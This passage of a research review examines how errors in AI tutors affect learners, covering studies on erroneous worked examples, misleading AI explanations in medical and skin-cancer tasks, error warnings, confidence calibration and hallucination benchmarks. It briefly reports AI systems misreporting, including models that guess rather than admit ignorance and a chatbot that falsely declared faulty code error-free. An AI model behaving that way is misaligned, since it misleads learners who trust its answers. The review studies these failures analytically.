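Long before chatbots, teachers and researchers used errors to provoke thought through erroneous worked examples, which are step-by-step solutions containing a deliberate mistake for the student to find, explain and fix. McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015), in *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, gave 390 middle-school students lessons on decimals. Some solved ordinary problems, and others corrected mistakes by imaginary students, with feedback from the software. The two groups did about equally well right after the lessons. On a test a week later, the students who had corrected mistakes did better, though they had liked the lessons less.

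In *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples*, Große and Renkl (2007) taught probability with either correct solutions only or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Learners who already knew a fair amount did better on unfamiliar problems after studying the mixture. Learners who knew little did better with correct solutions only, though highlighting the errors in the mixture helped them.

In a related approach, students teach the LLM. Kucharavy, Vallez and Percia David (2025), in *LLMs Protégés*, had students tutor an LLM with gaps in its knowledge and found that this improved the students' own learning. A student in the teacher's role expects the LLM to make mistakes and is responsible for correcting them.

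*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) grants that a student might learn to think critically by catching a tutor's error, but its developers still try to make as few errors as possible. They are surely right. The mistake in an erroneous example is usually a common misconception that an expert chose because it is worth discussing, and the student knows it is there and later learns the correct step. Nobody chooses a hallucination for its teaching value, and the student is neither told where it is nor shown the correction. A student given a general warning knows only that mistakes exist somewhere, which is much less than Große and Renkl's weaker learners needed.

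### Good explanations for bad answers

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students who hadn't yet begun their main hospital placements to three groups of 37. All the students answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, one saw correct AI-generated explanations, and one saw misleading ones that often started from true premises and ended in a false conclusion.

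In a news report on the trial, Solan (2026) writes that students' accuracy was 21% with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students given misleading explanations were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so they could no longer rely on their own doubt to decide which answers to check.

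The students followed the false explanations. In the group that received them, 70% of wrong answers were the option the explanation promoted, and these made up 64% of all the group's answers. Without explanations, students chose the same options about 20% of the time.

The figure for correct explanations is much harder to understand. If students follow explanations, those who saw correct ones should have scored far above 23%. Perhaps the correct explanations didn't point as clearly to one option, or perhaps the questions had unusually attractive wrong answers. The trial doesn't prove that correct AI explanations are useless to students. In another randomised trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who had an LLM's help made more accurate diagnoses than those who didn't. They also did better than the LLM alone, so they must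 have overruled some of its mistakes.

Teng and colleagues' students also had little knowledge to help them resist wrong answers. Exam questions of this type usually offer about five options, so 21% is close to what guessing would produce. The explanations in the study were either entirely right or entirely wrong, which real explanations seldom are.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic mixture of right and wrong answers. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI, which classified ten of them correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and how confident it was. Others also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images, or an explanation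 written by an LLM.

| What people saw with the AI's prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Every addition that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, and the loss was always roughly 1.6 times the gain. We would expect this if explanations make people follow the AI more without helping them see when it is wrong. People gained overall because the AI was usually right. By these figures, adding an LLM explanation to the bare prediction helps on average as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

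Most tutors easily pass that mark, so a learner who can't judge explanations may still hand in better answers by believing them. But Xu and colleagues, like Teng and colleagues, measured decisions made with the AI's help and didn't test what people could do afterwards on their own. A student who accepts a wrong rule may keep applying it to later problems, whereas a wrong diagnosis in an experiment affects only one photograph.

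The explanations were hard to fault because they seldom included anything made up. In one case the AI mistook a mole for melanoma, and the LLM explained that one half of the mole didn't match the other. This is a real warning sign of melanoma, and an irregular mole can seem to show it, so someone who checked the explanation against the photograph could easily have found the mismatch.

### How far prior knowledge protects

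Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, calls expertise a firewall. In the article, Xu says experts can check an explanation against what they know, but for someone with less experience it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them."

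The firewall may be less solid than it sounds, because the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The laypeople started at about 70%, on a task with only two possible answers, so their accuracy could drop much further.

A comparison with 320 medical students is fairer because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues counted how many people in each group were "deferential", meaning they were never right when the AI was wrong. The share was an estimated 7 percentage points higher among the students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13), so the difference is probably real but could be tiny. The label is a bit unfair, since a student who ignored the AI but didn't recognise the disease would also count as deferential.

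Even the physicians deferred to the AI more often, by 19 points, when they saw its suggestion and an LLM explanation before making their own diagnosis. Knowledge probably protects people best if they use it before they read the answer. General training in AI doesn't fully protect them either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI literacy course still did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors.

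In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students to choose medicines for 15 patients. Each student divided 100 percentage points among five options, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then revised the numbers. The advice was right 73% of the time. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw an explanation. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong.

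Students who were able but unsure lost the most from explanations of wrong advice, 12.4 points, which suggests that knowledge alone does not protect learners. They gained only 3.6 points from explanations of correct advice. Students who knew little but felt certain gained 9.9 points from explanations of correct advice and lost only about 2.5 from explanations of wrong advice.

Bad advice presumably hurts able students more partly because they are more likely to have a right answer to give up. Students who doubt a right answer also give it up more easily. At these rates, explanations would hurt able but unsure students overall unless the AI was right more than about 78% of the time.

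This matters for disclosure because teachers usually hope to make students less certain. A student who doubts only the tutor is safer, but one who is warned that the tutor can make mistakes and starts to doubt their own work too might be more likely to abandon a right answer.

In Steinbach and colleagues' maths experiment, learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to how it affected their learning. Li and colleagues did find larger drops among those who knew less. The errors in the maths experiment may have been obvious enough for nearly everyone to sense that something was wrong. The experiment may also have been too small to detect the difference, since detecting this kind of interaction takes many more participants than a simple comparison does.

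### When an error teaches and when it misleads

Most of the disagreement between these experiments goes away if an error has two possible effects, depending on whether the learner notices it. Let v be the chance that the learner notices, g the study time saved by what the learner gains from working out what is wrong, and L, as before, the cost of absorbing the error. On average, an error helps when

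v × g > (1 − v) × L

With L again at 20 minutes, if learners notice 15% of errors, as the reports in the statistics experiment suggest, each error they notice would have to save them 113 minutes of study to make up for the ones they miss. If they notice 92%, as the engineering students did, each would have to save them less than two minutes. The same tutor could therefore do harm in an introductory course but almost none in a revision class.

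How easily a learner notices an error depends on what they can compare it with. The errors that Herklotz and colleagues counted in the statistics mock exam ranged from single wrong words, through refusals to accept a correct answer, to wrong explanations of statistical concepts. A student whose correct answer the tutor rejects has a reason to object, but a beginner who gets a wrong explanation of correlation has nothing to check it against. The errors also clustered. Two tasks had more than 30 faulty comments each, so a whole class could pick up the same mistake and find that everyone agreed.

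Learners don't always benefit from noticing an error. In programming, the computer reports many errors automatically, but *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student whose chatbot failed several times to fix faulty code and eventually said that the code had no errors and the exercise therefore had no solution. The student could see that something was wrong but couldn't tell whether the fault lay with the code, the chatbot or the exercise. For learners in that position, g may be close to zero, or negative if they spend an hour on the problem and give up.

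Spending more time on a task is therefore an ambiguous sign. The learners who got all-wrong feedback spent more time and gained, and erroneous examples are designed to be slow work. But extra time helps only if the learner has something to work with, such as enough knowledge, a source to consult or a teacher to ask. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, make a similar point about medicine. They contrast Teng and colleagues' trial with a year-long survey of 372 senior medical students who used AI tools on hospital placements under experienced doctors. Students who used the tools more reported better AI literacy later, and better AI literacy was associated with higher scores for critical thinking. Ong and colleagues think that supervision and having to work through real cases may explain the difference. However,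 the students rated themselves, and nobody planted errors to see whether they would catch them.

Li recommends waiting to give students a chatbot until they have already been introduced to a concept, for example when they are preparing for a test. That would raise v, because students would then know enough to notice when a reply contradicts the textbook. But it would also withhold the tutor from beginners, who arguably need the help most, and a school can't enforce the delay when every student has a chatbot at home. The alternative is to change what the tutor tells beginners. Li, Song and colleagues later tested chatbots that express uncertainty or give shorter answers in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026).

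## Experiments on general warnings

In theory, a general warning should make learners doubt every answer a little more without helping them see which ones are wrong. Researchers have tested fixed notices on medical students, schoolchildren, undergraduates and online volunteers. Some notices changed what people did and others didn't. The results differ partly because the notices differed, but probably more because the experiments differed in what they could detect.

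### ChatGPT's own notice

The best-known notice is OpenAI's on ChatGPT: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak and colleagues prominently showed this warning to some of their 186 fourth-year medical students but not the rest. Each student read three patient descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. Students then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the diagnosis they had not chosen, and could switch. They switched in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

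The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so ChatGPT's advice was never clearly right or wrong. The trial measures how willing students are to follow ChatGPT when it disagrees with them, but it can't show whether a warning improves calibration.

Even as a measure of willingness, the result is less certain than the title's claim that the warnings "fail". The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). Starting from a switching rate of 15.3%, this corresponds to a range of roughly 8% to 32%, so the warning could have halved switching or doubled it.

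Kıyak and colleagues explain the result as a floor effect, in which the students already found ChatGPT so unconvincing that a warning could not reduce its influence further. The students gave ChatGPT's advice an average weight of 0.15, half the 0.30 found in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking.

That may be true, but the trial didn't test it, because no group started out trusting ChatGPT. The comparison with 0.30 is also unreliable, because with only two diagnoses to choose from, the weight of advice equals the switching rate. A student whose confidence in the first diagnosis dropped from 90% to 60% still scores 0, although in a numerical task the same student could have moved part of the way towards the advice. A switching rate of 15% also leaves room for a decrease.

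The warning may have made students think a little more. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who were warned explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who were not. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same one-sentence ChatGPT notice on 603 American adults, divided into six groups of about 100. Several groups read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually help everyone. One of these groups saw the notice after the article. Another read a 174-word explanation before it of why AI systems can be biased or make things up. All participants rated, from 0 to 10, how much they trusted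 AI-generated information and how much they agreed with claims like those in the article.

The notice had no significant effect on trust or on agreement with the article. The evidence against an effect on agreement was moderately strong, as the data were almost six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one. The longer explanation lowered people's trust in AI but didn't significantly change how much they agreed with the article, and the same happened in a second experiment with 620 people.

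In that second experiment, people agreed less when the article was followed by a note that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading, with a summary of the main criticisms. When people got both the explanation and the note, the article no longer had a detectable influence.

Spearing and colleagues suspect that readers who distrusted ChatGPT still didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with its arguments. Beginners in most school subjects are in the same position. But the experiment differs from tutoring, because opinions about tax cuts depend on politics as well as on what someone has just read. Readers also had no real chance to follow the advice to "Check important info", because only a one-minute word puzzle separated the article from the questions.

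### A fox that "can make mistakes"

Warnings had a clearer effect on schoolchildren, though on a different behaviour, help-seeking. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) studied 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who practised systems of linear equations for 15 minutes in each of two lessons. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave them hints. In each class, 12 randomly chosen students saw a pop-up that said "Maddox can make mistakes" and told them to read his messages thoughtfully and think critically about his guidance. The other students' pop-up only asked them to read the messages carefully. Both versions appeared three times, whenever the program introduced a new method.

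Warned students asked for 45% more hints per step than the others, averaging 1.09 compared with 0.75 (p = 0.02). The groups didn't differ significantly in number of errors or time taken. The researchers also planned to compare test scores, but many students missed the second test because classes were cancelled, so they couldn't determine whether either group learned more.

The result is somewhat fragile. The researchers compared three outcomes, and a strict correction for multiple comparisons would put p = 0.02 just outside significance. Hint requests also varied so much between students that a few heavy users could account for much of the gap. Finally, only the warned students read an instruction to think critically, which may have caused some of the effect.

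Maddox's hints contained no mistakes because the researchers had written them all in advance. The experiment therefore can't show whether a warning helps students catch errors, but it is a fair test of whether an unnecessary warning does harm. There was no sign that students stopped using the hints.

It is surprising that students asked for more help after being warned that the tutor could be wrong. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that students may have questioned a hint and asked for another to clarify it. This would be a weak check, since both hints come from the same source. They also suggest that the warning may have made students less sure of themselves. Students who can no longer treat the tutor as an authority have to judge each step alone, and may ask for more help as a result. Other possibilities are that students clicked through the hints to reach the answer, or that some wanted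 to catch the tutor making a mistake.

The program's logs could help distinguish skipping the work from checking. Several hint requests in a row before any attempt at the step would suggest skipping, while a request after the student had entered something would more likely suggest checking. Students might also have made fewer errors if the extra hints had been useful, but they didn't.

With an LLM tutor, the extra requests would expose students to more errors. If 7% of the hints were faulty, the same rate as for comments in the statistics mock exam, the warned students would see about eight faulty hints per 100 steps and the others about five. The warning would be worthwhile only if it also made students noticeably better at spotting errors.

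### An AI that repeats one mistake

Unlike the other researchers, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, also tested what people did without the AI after using it. Participants in their three experiments played doctors who used a simple rule to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. In one version, the patient was ill if the sample had more dark cells than light ones. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of the same kind, such as those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, including five of the kind it had got wrong.

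| Experiment and group | Errors on that kind of sample, AI on | Errors on that kind of sample, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: read "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: read "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: read no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

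The first experiment tested the effect of framing on 175 university students. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, a second read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither statement. The true error rate was 17%. The "20% wrong" group made the fewest errors, and Vicente and Matute conclude from this that designers should emphasise the error rate.

The order of the three groups fits that advice, but the statistical support for it is weak. The information a group received accounted for about 4% of the variation in errors. The only significant difference was in the second half of the AI phase, when the group told "20% wrong" made fewer errors than the group given no figure. The difference between the two framings was far from significant, and no groups differed significantly when the AI was off.

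An earlier experiment by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute describe, therefore conflicts with their own results less than it seems to. Kim and Song used a survival puzzle set in a desert. They told some people that the AI had a 20% error rate, others that it had 80% accuracy, and a third group nothing about its performance. People given either figure trusted the AI less and accepted fewer of its suggestions than people given none, and which figure they saw made no difference. Lacson and colleagues, however, found that the framing mattered in a task where people had to spot a letter among other letters. On balance, telling people a rate seems to matter more than whether it counts successes or failures.

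Afterwards, people who had read "80% correct" guessed that the AI had been wrong 35% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had read "20% wrong" and 22% for those who had read no figure. Some of the first group may have misread the question and entered how often the AI was right. If they didn't, it is hard to accept Vicente and Matute's explanation for this group's errors, which is that they followed the AI because they thought it was especially reliable.

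The uninformed group estimated the AI's error rate most accurately but still followed its wrong suggestions most often. Having fairly well-calibrated trust in the AI overall didn't protect them from its individual errors.

The second experiment used a general warning. All 198 online participants read that AI recommendations can help to reduce human error, and half also read that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The warning cut errors from 30% to 17% on the samples the AI got wrong, and from 28% to 14% after the AI was off. (It accounted for about 4% of the variation.)

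The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that never saw the AI's suggestions. This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, with error rates of 32% and 35%. The group without the AI got 4% of the same samples wrong, far fewer than even the people who had just read that the AI could make mistakes.

That comparison covers only the samples on which the AI was wrong. Over all 60 samples, the warned group made errors on about 6% and the people working alone on about 3%. The AI helped with one kind of sample that people found hard, reducing errors from 13% to 5%.

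In the third experiment, unwarned people still got 24% of the critical samples wrong after the AI was turned off. They had picked up the AI's mistake even though they had passed a practice round on the rule before they started. A student who learns a false rule from a tutor and then takes an exam would be in a similar position.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning protected people at this stage, because the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI and the warned group didn't. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other. The two experiments used the same warning, so their results can be combined. On average, weighted by the number of participants, the warning reduced errors by about 8 percentage points with the AI on and 12 with it off. The second reduction is large enough that the effect is probably real. It also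 matters more for learners, because a tutor is meant to improve what they can do without it.

These experiments couldn't show how much harm a warning can do, though. People working alone were right about 97% of the time, so anyone who ignored the AI would have done very well. So the warnings did no visible harm on samples where the AI was right. A student stuck on an algebra problem has much more to lose by ignoring the tutor. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people who read that a model might be biased trusted it less, even though it was fair.

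### Reminders inside each reply

A tutor can also repeat the warning in its replies. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested this with 199 students in a database course at a Canadian university. The students could use a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment worth bonus marks. Only for some students, chosen at random, did the tutor end its replies with a reminder to verify the information because it might not have the full context.

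The students answered the first question alone and then revised their answers with the tutor's help. GPT-4 did poorly on this question, so the errors were genuine, which is unusual in this research. When students revised, their scores fell by an average of 0.14 out of 1 without the reminder and 0.05 with it (p = 0.06). Across all groups, students' confidence rose by nearly a point on a seven-point scale while their answers got worse.

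The reminder may well have helped, but the evidence is borderline, and even the students who saw it did slightly worse after consulting the tutor than before. Because the tutor was mostly misleading on this question, relying on it less was bound to look beneficial. The trial can't show whether these students would also have ignored good advice.

The reminder seems to have led students to write longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22 (p = 0.03), perhaps because they explained more of their own reasoning. But nobody mentioned the reminder when the researchers asked for comments. Many students said instead that their trust depended on the instructor having approved the tutor, and one would not trust it unless the professor guaranteed it. A teacher who hands out an AI tutor in class may therefore raise students' trust by more than a reminder lowers it.

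Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, then tested a very similar reminder with both right and wrong advice. Each of their 400 online participants answered two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered once alone and once after seeing advice from GPT-4o. About a quarter saw the advice with the reminder, and another quarter saw it with nothing added. The researchers arranged for about half of the advice on the logic questions to be wrong.

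The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. In the jar task, "better" advice was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate, and "worse" advice was not. Both d′ and c are calculated from the percentages. d′ measures how well people told good advice from bad, and c measures their lean towards accepting or rejecting advice, with negative values indicating a lean towards accepting.

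| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed right advice | 66% | 71% |
| Logic: followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| Logic: sensitivity (d′) | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Logic: bias (c) | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| Jars: fully adopted better advice | 47% | 39% |
| Jars: fully adopted worse advice | 32% | 21% |
| Jars: sensitivity (d′) | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Jars: bias (c) | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The results of the jar task roughly matched the theory. With the reminder, people adopted less of the advice, good and bad, and were only slightly better at telling the two apart. On the logic questions, people with the reminder followed less of the wrong advice but no less of the right advice. Among all these experiments, only this result looks like better discrimination from a fixed sentence.

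This result would be good news if it proved reliable. People can act on a reminder to verify the answer to a logic question, because everything they need to check it is on the page, whereas they can't count the beans in a photograph. But people who saw the reminder spent hardly any longer on the advice than people who didn't, which is hard to explain if they were checking it. The result also comes from two questions and about 100 people per group. The researchers tested several measures for each of three interventions, so a p-value of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

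### Why the results differ

Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects of those they examined. Only three of the 18 studies in their table tested a general warning: the trial with medical students, the article on economics, and Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment. Including the tissue experiments and the two classroom trials, which aren't in the table, makes the overall results slightly more favourable, but still mixed.

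The results were mixed partly because some errors were easier to see than others. In the tissue task, anyone who looked carefully could see that the AI was wrong, so a warning only had to get people to look. The readers of the economics article lacked the knowledge to spot errors, and the medical students had no error to find. In the checking rule, a warning can raise a learner's estimate of p, the chance of an error, but it doesn't raise q, the chance of finding the error. Warnings should therefore work better on an equation that students can test than on an account of the causes of a war.

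People's starting trust matters too, since a warning can only stop them from following advice they would otherwise have followed. But reported trust is a poor guide to how much people will rely on an AI. Before the assignment, the database students rated their trust in chatbots' answers at 3.15 out of 7, below the midpoint. They still revised their answers for the worse after talking to one, and the reminder seems to have reduced the damage. This counts somewhat against the idea of a credibility floor, because students who reported low trust in chatbots still seem to have relied on them enough for a warning to help.

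Whether the same change in behaviour helps or harms can depend on how much of the advice is wrong. In the jar task, the reminder reduced full adoption by 11 percentage points when the advice was worse than the person's own estimate and by 8 points when it was better. If avoiding worse advice counts as much as missing better advice, the reminder helps overall only when more than about 42% of the advice is worse. Its benefits and harms roughly balanced in this experiment, where much of the advice was bad. With a tutor that gives 90 right answers out of 100, the same shift would stop learners from adopting about one wrong answer and about seven right ones.

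Finally, the researchers measured different things. Vicente and Matute counted errors with and without the AI, Kıyak and colleagues counted changed diagnoses, and Nagashima and colleagues counted requests for hints. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because skepticism, verification and reliance are distinct.

Together, three of the trials suggest that a warning may get learners to engage slightly more with the tutor. Warned schoolchildren asked for more hints, warned database students wrote longer messages, and warned medical students were somewhat more likely to argue with the tutor. Each result is weak on its own, and none shows that anyone found an error. The trials also suggest that what learners gain from engaging more depends on whether they know enough to judge what the tutor tells them.

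### Whether people stop noticing

A student who uses an AI tutor all year will see its warning hundreds of times, far more often than participants did in any of these experiments. The Tokyo trial lasted two lessons, and the online tasks took about 15 minutes or less. There is no sound evidence yet on whether people stop noticing AI warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring whatever appears in the usual place for notices. In this small survey, 52 people read short texts about finance, health and AI, with or without a disclaimer, and rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Texts about AI with a banner at the top scored 3.11, compared with 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer.

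But this means that people gave a middling score to the influence of a disclaimer that wasn't there, so the ratings can't be measuring the disclaimer's influence. Each person also saw only about ten texts, too few to show the effect of repetition. One survey respondent said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so increased their confidence in it. Research on advisers who disclose a conflict of interest would predict this reversal, though one comment doesn't show that it is common.

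The two null results for ChatGPT's own sentence may be a better clue. Many people in those trials, including those in the groups without a warning, had presumably seen the sentence before. The experiments in which a notice had some effect used unfamiliar wording, often with an unfamiliar system. People may have stopped noticing ChatGPT's sentence, or both groups may have already taken it into account before the trial began. The studies differ in so many other ways that the pattern could also be a coincidence. A trial that gave people the same task with either the familiar sentence or a new one would be cheap to run and would help to show whether familiarity matters.

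By contrast, people may forget a warning that they see only once. Vicente and Matute showed theirs at the start. In their first experiment, people who had read "20% wrong" stayed about equally careful throughout the AI phase, while people who had read no figure followed the AI more and more. But in the third experiment, warned people also made more errors in the second half than in the first, so the effect of a warning may fade within minutes.

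Bo, Wan and Anderson expect a fixed reminder to lose its effect over time, much as false alarms do. They think it will work best for new users and for tutors that students use only occasionally. To make the effect last longer, they suggest varying the wording within the conversation, or showing the reminder only when errors are especially likely. Showing it selectively would also spare learners most of the needless doubt, but it requires a tutor that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong.

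## Experiments on uncertainty and sources shown with each answer

A tutor that warns students only when it is probably wrong needs to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong. There are three ways to get this estimate from an LLM without knowing the right answer.

### Estimating confidence in a single answer

Using word probabilities takes the least computation of the ways to estimate a tutor's uncertainty. An LLM gives every possible next word a probability before it picks one. Suppose a tutor has written "2x + 2y" for the dog daycare's fence and gives a minus sign a probability of 0.7 and a plus sign 0.25. A developer can see from those numbers that the next symbol is in doubt. This method works for short answers but badly for long explanations, because there are many good ways to word the same point. If an explanation has fifty words with a probability of 0.98 each, its overall probability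 is only 0.36, even if every sentence is true.

The developer can instead ask the model the same question several times and check how often the answers agree. If nine attempts in ten give 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, the confidence is 90%. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that differently worded versions of the same answer count as agreement. But Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* that ten answers cost ten times as much as one, which they consider too expensive for real-time feedback.

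Or the developer can prompt the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. This takes one extra line in the instructions and works with any model. But the score comes from the same process that produced the answer, so it can easily be wrong too.

These methods all measure how strongly the model favors an answer, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is right. A model that has learned a common misconception may assign it a high probability, repeat it ten times out of ten and give it a confidence rating of 95%.

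### Calibration error in ten answers

A tutor's confidence is well calibrated if the answers it marks as 80% likely are right 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |share right − average confidence|

Here are ten invented answers in two bands.

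| Band | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 5 | 90% | 4 (80%) | 10 points |
| Low confidence | 5 | 60% | 2 (40%) | 20 points |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, so the tutor's confidence is off by 15 points on average. (A real test needs hundreds of answers, since a single answer here moves a band by 20 points.)

A developer could reduce the calibration error to zero by relabelling the bands 80% and 40%. A tutor that put 60% on all ten answers would also have a calibration error of zero, because six of the ten are right, but its scores wouldn't help a student tell which six. Students therefore need scores that also discriminate between right and wrong answers. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties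 counting as half. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right one scores higher in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong one scores higher in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24 = 0.71, compared with 0.5 for chance.

That is close to what real models achieve. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) treats 0.71 as consistent with the average in published studies, and cites an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 model-task combinations. It also notes that calibration and discrimination correlate only weakly in practice, so a company that advertises a well-calibrated tutor has not shown that its labels will help learners find errors.

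### How often current models guess

The bluntest signal of uncertainty is to give no answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that compares AI models, tests whether models hold back when they should. It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health, science and software, and calculates

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

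The rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it fails to give the right one.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their maximum effort settings. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported higher rates for OpenAI's next models, at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra also ranked second among all models for the number of facts it got right, so a model can be very knowledgeable and still guess often.

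A learner probably cares more about how many of the answers on the screen are wrong. For three of the models, the published scores are enough to work this out. (The row for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its net score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.)

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
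| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones than Gemini 4 Carbon. Someone who can check answers might accept that trade, but a novice who believes whatever the tutor writes would be better off with Carbon.

These error rates are much higher than a student would meet in school subjects, because the benchmark's makers removed questions that had become too easy, leaving hard factual recall. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can follow a student's half-finished work, which is where AI tutors do badly. A low hallucination rate also doesn't prove that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. Gemini 4 Argon may be declining a fair number of questions that it would have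 answered correctly.

According to *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025), which summarises an explanation by OpenAI's researchers, models guess because "I don't know" gets the same score in training as a wrong answer. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always better than admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis' net score subtracts a point for a wrong answer, so a guess with a chance p of being right scores p − (1 − p) points on average. Under that rule, guessing is better than admitting ignorance only when p is above one half.

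The explanation is plausible, and the gap between 4% and 59% suggests that companies have a good deal of control over how much their models guess. A school choosing a model for a tutor could reasonably check this figure before the model's overall ranking.

### A tutor that hedges every answer

Li and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that learners reported only about 15% of a statistics chatbot's errors. In a 2026 follow-up, they tested one version of the chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer and another that gave shorter answers. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the version that expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed.

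A hedge on every answer can't help anyone find the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is wrong once the student has seen a hedge is

P(wrong | hedge) = P(hedge | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(hedge)

If a tutor that is wrong 10% of the time hedges every answer, P(hedge | wrong) and P(hedge) are both 1, so a hedged answer still has a 10% chance of being wrong. Like the "low confidence" labels in the earlier example of 100 answers, a hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

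Constant hedging acts as a general warning inside the reply, like the reminders that Bo and colleagues tested, and it may have made the learners in Li and colleagues' study warier of every answer, right or wrong. Li and colleagues mention "chatbot disuse" and conclude that designers need to make the signal more credible and keep learners working when they turn away from the chatbot. Learners who stop using the tutor and open the textbook may do well, while those who stop and guess lose help that was usually right, so a group containing both could easily produce mixed results. Like the earlier experiment, this one was only quasi-experimental.

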